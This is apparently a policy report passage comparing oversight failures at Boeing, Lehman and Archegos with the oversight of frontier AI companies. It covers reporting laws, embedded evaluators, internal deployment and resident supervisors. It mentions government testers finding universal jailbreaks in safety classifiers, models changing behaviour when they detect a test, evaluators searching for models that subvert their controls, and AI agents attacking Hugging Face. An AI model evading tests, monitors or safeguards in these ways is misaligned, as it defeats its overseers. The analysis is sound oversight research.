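A regulator can partly solve this problem by collecting reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after a misunderstanding about when its crew could descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

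The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it reports in confidence. NASA's analysts remove the names, add the reports to a public database and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

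The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. These protections give people a reason to report promptly, and the reports bring together warnings that would otherwise stay inside separate airlines.

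Pilots used the ASRS to complain about the MAX. After the second crash, The Dallas Morning News found at least five reports about the aircraft in the database. In one, from November 2018, a captain called the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient". The ASRS had therefore received a pilot's objection to the missing information about four months before the second crash, although newspapers had also reported on MCAS by then. In two other reports, pilots described the nose dropping soon after they switched on the autopilot. MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so those two reports were probably about a different problem.

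Before the first crash, airline pilots could hardly have reported MCAS by name, because their manuals did not mention it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots knew its weaknesses, but the ASRS mainly serves people who operate and maintain aircraft. Reports are also voluntary, so their number does not show how common a hazard is. Once NASA has removed the names, the FAA cannot easily ask a reporter follow-up questions. NASA cannot ground an aircraft or order a repair, so even a clear, early warning depends on the FAA to act.

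## How far these causes apply to frontier AI companies

No American or European agency has to approve a frontier AI model before its developer starts using it, whereas the FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it. Governments learn about these models through new laws and voluntary arrangements.

### What governments can now learn

| Channel | What outsiders get | Status at the end of November 2026 |
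|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Test results and safeguards, as the company describes them | In use, partly under legal duties |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a register of developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed reports on marketed models, general ones on internal models, incident reports | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
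| UK AI Security Institute | The government's own test results | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Published findings, without confidential details | Voluntary, first projects announced |
| White House accord | A pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |

A system card, in which a company describes a new model's test results and safeguards, can contain unwelcome news. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a significant leap in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model. Reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and got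 answers to more than two dozen questions.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt, and send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives large developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report incidents. It also requires them to register with the state, whereas California has to work out for itself which companies its law covers.

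Neither state has an independent way to check what a company reports. Illinois has turned to audits in Senate Bill 315. Their usefulness will depend on whether the auditors see raw test results or only the company's account of them.

The EU's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer and require it to withdraw the model from the European market.

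The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Government testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then strengthened the filters. With this kind of testing, the government can know about a weakness before the firm does, which almost never happened with Boeing or Lehman.

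### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch anything that went wrong during training or internal use. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover all its uses, or how staff respond to alarms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before any final test would have taken place.

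Anthropic was the first to act. In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, it wrote that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. This gap is nearly the same as the knowledge lag, except that the evaluators are private organisations, not regulators.

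OpenAI named four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

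According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much more access than outside testers usually had, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects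 to deepen the arrangements.

The rules on publication matter just as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

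If Boeing had admitted evaluators on these terms in 2015, they could have found the ten-second simulator test, because it was in internal documents that an assessor of MCAS would naturally request. The June 2016 worries about repeated activation would have been harder to find because they were in emails between colleagues. If an engineer had mentioned them in conversation, the evaluators would have needed Boeing's confirmation or their own proof. This rule usefully guards against mistaken remarks, but it slows the most direct way of learning what worries the staff.

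Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full texts and that it redacts confidential information.

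Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but has not met Altman's pledge, and judging by the published terms, he seems right. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which sets an easier standard. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord does not promise employee-like access.

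### Two papers on internal deployment

Kwon and Casper compared the European, Californian and New York rules, as they stood in January 2026, with a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps in how these rules treat models that a company uses internally.

Some rules may not apply to a company's internal use of its models. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how long staff use the model, how many of them use it, or how much they rely on its output. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use" but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that this exemption protects a model that speeds up commercial development, but its limits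 are untested. The federal bill would ban non-compliant deployment, but it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could not break the ban by using a model only internally.

The rules also assume that a product stays roughly the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with more training and new tools. By March it may do much more than it could in January, although no single adjustment seemed large enough to report. When the next quarterly summary arrives, it will describe a system that is still changing.

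A gap remains in what regulators can find out. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but to know which company to ask, they would need facts about computing power and capabilities that only the company has. New York's register helps regulators find the developers, but not the models those developers use internally. The EU's code requires detailed model reports only for models on the market, so for purely internal ones European officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

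Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies and give the drawbacks of each. A legal duty could depend on how a company uses a system, for example whether it relies on the system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the right systems, but a regulator would have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power a model uses while running would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could also receive underlying test data instead of summaries, and could block a company's public releases until its internal models comply.

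Charnock and colleagues ask what exactly a company should report. They define an internally deployed model by its work, such as writing training code or generating training data, and include models that the public can also use. This seems sensible, because selling a model to customers does not make it safer when it helps to train its successor. Their list covers capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and gives priority to four questions:

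- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

OpenAI's monitors twice flagged suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack, and testing continued both times. If OpenAI had published an answer to the question about monitoring, outsiders could have held the company to it.

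The paper recommends that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Companies could object that these reports would expose research plans to competitors or help an attacker find weaknesses in the safeguards. To limit these risks, the paper recommends that companies publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This solves most of the secrecy problem, but companies will still be reluctant to tell a regulator that their safeguards are weak.

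Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could also understate its risks, but they think the temptation is weak because published claims create a written record that others can check later. This looks optimistic given the older cases. Boeing's written record helped investigators only after the crashes, and Lehman published an inflated liquidity figure that two agencies left uncorrected.

### How well each cause fits

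| Cause in the older cases | Counterpart at AI companies | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing employees did the FAA's checks | Companies test their own models | Partial |
| Boeing strengthened MCAS after assessing it | Companies train a model further, or give it new tools, after a test | Close |
| Boeing presented MCAS as part of Speed Trim, and Archegos was a "family office" | A company calls operational use "research" | Close |
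| Lehman shrank its debts at the end of each quarter | Companies know when internal-use reports are due | Weak so far |
| Each bank saw only its own dealings with Archegos | Agencies and evaluators each see part of a company's work | Partial |
| Boeing had no duty to report the ten-second test | Reporting duties cover only serious incidents | Partial |
| Boeing staff feared the consequences of speaking up | OpenAI dismissed staff who had dealt with evaluators | Disputed |
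| The FAA and the New York Fed knew and waited | No American agency has a clear power to stop internal use | Not yet tested |

Unlike Boeing's authorized representatives (ARs), who owed a duty to the FAA, people who test models at an AI company owe no such duty to a government. This difference may not matter much, since the ARs told the FAA little about MCAS. But delegation gave the FAA someone to blame and authority it could revoke.

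Further training is a closer match to the MCAS redesign, and probably a harder problem. Investigators could date the approval of Boeing's one large change, but an AI company may make hundreds of small changes with no approval to look up. The EU's code calls for companies to update a model report when capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools, but it lets the company judge what is material. Boeing made a similar judgement when it decided that repeated MCAS activation was no worse than a single one.

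Internal deployment, like Archegos's swaps, used to fall outside every required report. SB 53 has partly changed this, and California now gets a quarterly summary. The more lasting resemblance is that the label "research" could exempt a model, much as "family office" exempted Archegos. Such an exemption makes sense for a small experiment, but much less for a model that writes the code its developer depends on.

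There is no evidence yet that AI companies arrange their activity around reporting dates, but one proposal by Charnock and colleagues could give them a reason to. They suggest that a company report what share of its internal computing goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. With a report every 90 days, the average would leave out about two months in three, and the company would know which ones. Averaging over the whole period would remove this incentive with little extra work.

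Scattered information is a risk because companies want to keep their evaluators separate. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could leave nobody able to see a problem common to several companies, as happened with Archegos's banks. METR has already shown an alternative with a joint assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe the assessment as the first of its kind.

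Frontier AI companies now have a duty to report that Boeing did not have, but the threshold for reporting is high. If the Californian official who discussed the Hugging Face attack was right, 700 agents could break into another company without triggering a mandatory report. Boeing's ten-second test would have fallen even further below the threshold, since nothing had happened outside a simulator. Regulators learn of a hazard through incident rules only after it has caused an incident, and the most useful warnings in the Boeing case came before that.

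The evidence on whether AI staff fear speaking up is recent but thin. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Both sides may be sincere, because talking to an evaluator can mean sharing sensitive information. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but that is one person's report, and nobody has published a survey of AI staff like the one Boeing ran in 2016.

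On slow action, it is unclear whether regulators have the powers they would need over frontier AI companies. If METR reported that a company's internal model was dangerous, it isn't clear which American official could order the company to switch it off. The European Commission can remove a model from the market, but that does little about a model that was never released. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to ground the 737 MAX immediately in December 2018, although it waited.

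### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies publish much more about their products' dangers than Boeing did. They announce new dangerous capabilities partly because the same results show how powerful a model is, while an aircraft manufacturer would not normally advertise that its aircraft had become more hazardous. Governments can also test a model directly and repeatedly without risking anyone's life, provided the company gives them access and the model stays contained in the test environment. The FAA had to rely on Boeing's simulators and documents for much of what it knew about MCAS.

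Other differences make the AI problem harder. MCAS followed the same rules whether or not it was being tested, but an AI model may detect that it is in a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. A good test result therefore proves less about an AI model than about an aircraft part.

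The company may also be unable to measure what its model can do. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research and programming ability, but they concede that both are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too high for the results to mean much. Boeing, by contrast, could time its test pilot. When a company cannot measure a capability, the delay is in discovering it, and a stricter reporting rule will not shorten that delay.

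A reporting rule might even lengthen the delay. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicted the same effect for product tests. Direct government testing partly avoids this problem because the company no longer decides whether the test takes place.

### How much can change during a delay

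While the FAA was unaware of the 737 MAX redesign, the hazard spread to more aircraft but did not grow more powerful. AI capabilities can grow a lot over a delay of that length. Researchers often measure them by the length of task a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) over a delay of *t* days.

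Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported a doubling time of roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table applies each rate to two delays: the 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, and the 31 months between the approval of the MCAS redesign and the first crash.

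| Doubling time | Growth in 84 days | Growth in 31 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.9 times | About 1,500 times |
| 4 months | 1.6 times | About 200 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | About 20 times |

At the four-month rate, if a company's best model could do a one-hour task when a hazard appeared, its best model 84 days later could do tasks of more than an hour and a half. After 31 months, its best model could do tasks of over 200 hours, or more than five working weeks. A regulator who learned about the original hazard then would be learning about a model that the company no longer used.

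This is only an illustration. The answers in the right-hand column vary by a factor of about 70 depending on the published rate used, and nobody knows whether any of these rates will last for 31 months. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. At the four-month rate, the model in the example would pass that limit after 16 months, about halfway through the delay.

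Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can work for 200 hours isn't 200 times as harmful as one that can work for an hour, and it may have better safeguards. The weakness in the Medicare portal didn't grow by 60% while OpenAI was silent. But the calculation suggests that the assessment a regulator is relying on can become outdated during a delay of a few months, which would be short in aviation.

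### The proposals and the older cases

Whistleblower protection would address the fear that Boeing's ARs described. SB 53 already protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about each concern. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role might not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. A wider law should probably also cover conversations with embedded evaluators, because protecting people who write to officials may not help someone in Korbak's position.

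Companies can reasonably object that such a law would let staff disclose secrets on the pretext of safety. Confidential reporting to a neutral body, as in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, might be a compromise. But protecting employees who give warnings only helps if someone acts on them, and managers at Boeing and Credit Suisse mostly failed to act even when employees spoke plainly.

Outside auditors would reduce a company's control over its own results, but it matters who the auditors are. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check governance and security and run tests that don't require such access. The New York Fed's stress tests of Lehman support this division. The Fed had nothing to gain from a good result,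 and its test showed a shortfall where Lehman's own showed a surplus.

Private auditors risk not being hired again by the client they audit. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Boeing's ARs had a similar conflict of interest, though none of this shows that Accenture or Goodfire will be lenient.

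Public auditors cost more and take longer to hire. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Private evaluators are small by comparison. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for about 142 days of OpenAI's review of its own records at $500,000 a day.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that Congress require frontier AI companies to join an industry self-regulator, through which they would oversee each other under a new federal agency. He bases the proposal on FINRA, the body that American securities brokers must join. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, subject to the SEC's approval, and funds its $1.3 billion budget by charging them. Under the proposal, minor changes to testing rules could take effect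 at once, and the agency could reverse them afterwards. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release.

The proposal's main strength is that it binds every competitor. A company that delays a release for safety now loses customers to one that does not, and a common rule would reduce that loss. The body could also pay market salaries. It could combine information from all its members, which nobody did for Archegos's banks.

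Its record in finance is less encouraging. Bernie Madoff ran his enormous fraud as a broker, though Thomas argues that he could hide among thousands of firms in a way that no frontier AI company could. That is fair, but a small membership creates another risk. With perhaps a dozen members, each holding a board seat, the companies could easily agree on rules that suit them all. The tobacco companies' long silence shows how well a few rivals can cooperate. Independent directors and an agency willing to overrule the board would help, so the plan still needs a capable regulator.

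Resident supervisors, government staff based inside the companies, could read internal messages, attend meetings and ask about a test on the day it went wrong. At Davis-Besse and Lehman, officials got information sooner because they were on site, but that did not ensure that they understood it or passed it on.

The usual objections to resident supervisors are about security, cost and capture. Giving more people access creates more ways for a model or trade secret to leak, and even METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the work on the company's premises reduces this risk. The cost looks manageable because there are few companies. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size at five AI companies would total at most 100 people, not counting specialists.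 Capture is harder to prevent, since supervisors who spend years with a company's staff may come to share their views or hope for a job there. Bank regulators try to limit this by rotating supervisors and making them wait before they join a firm they have supervised.

A resident would also need a legal right to see internal models and a named official who must respond to a warning within a fixed time. The monitors at Lehman had access, but when they found that the reserve was overstated, nobody at either agency had to respond.
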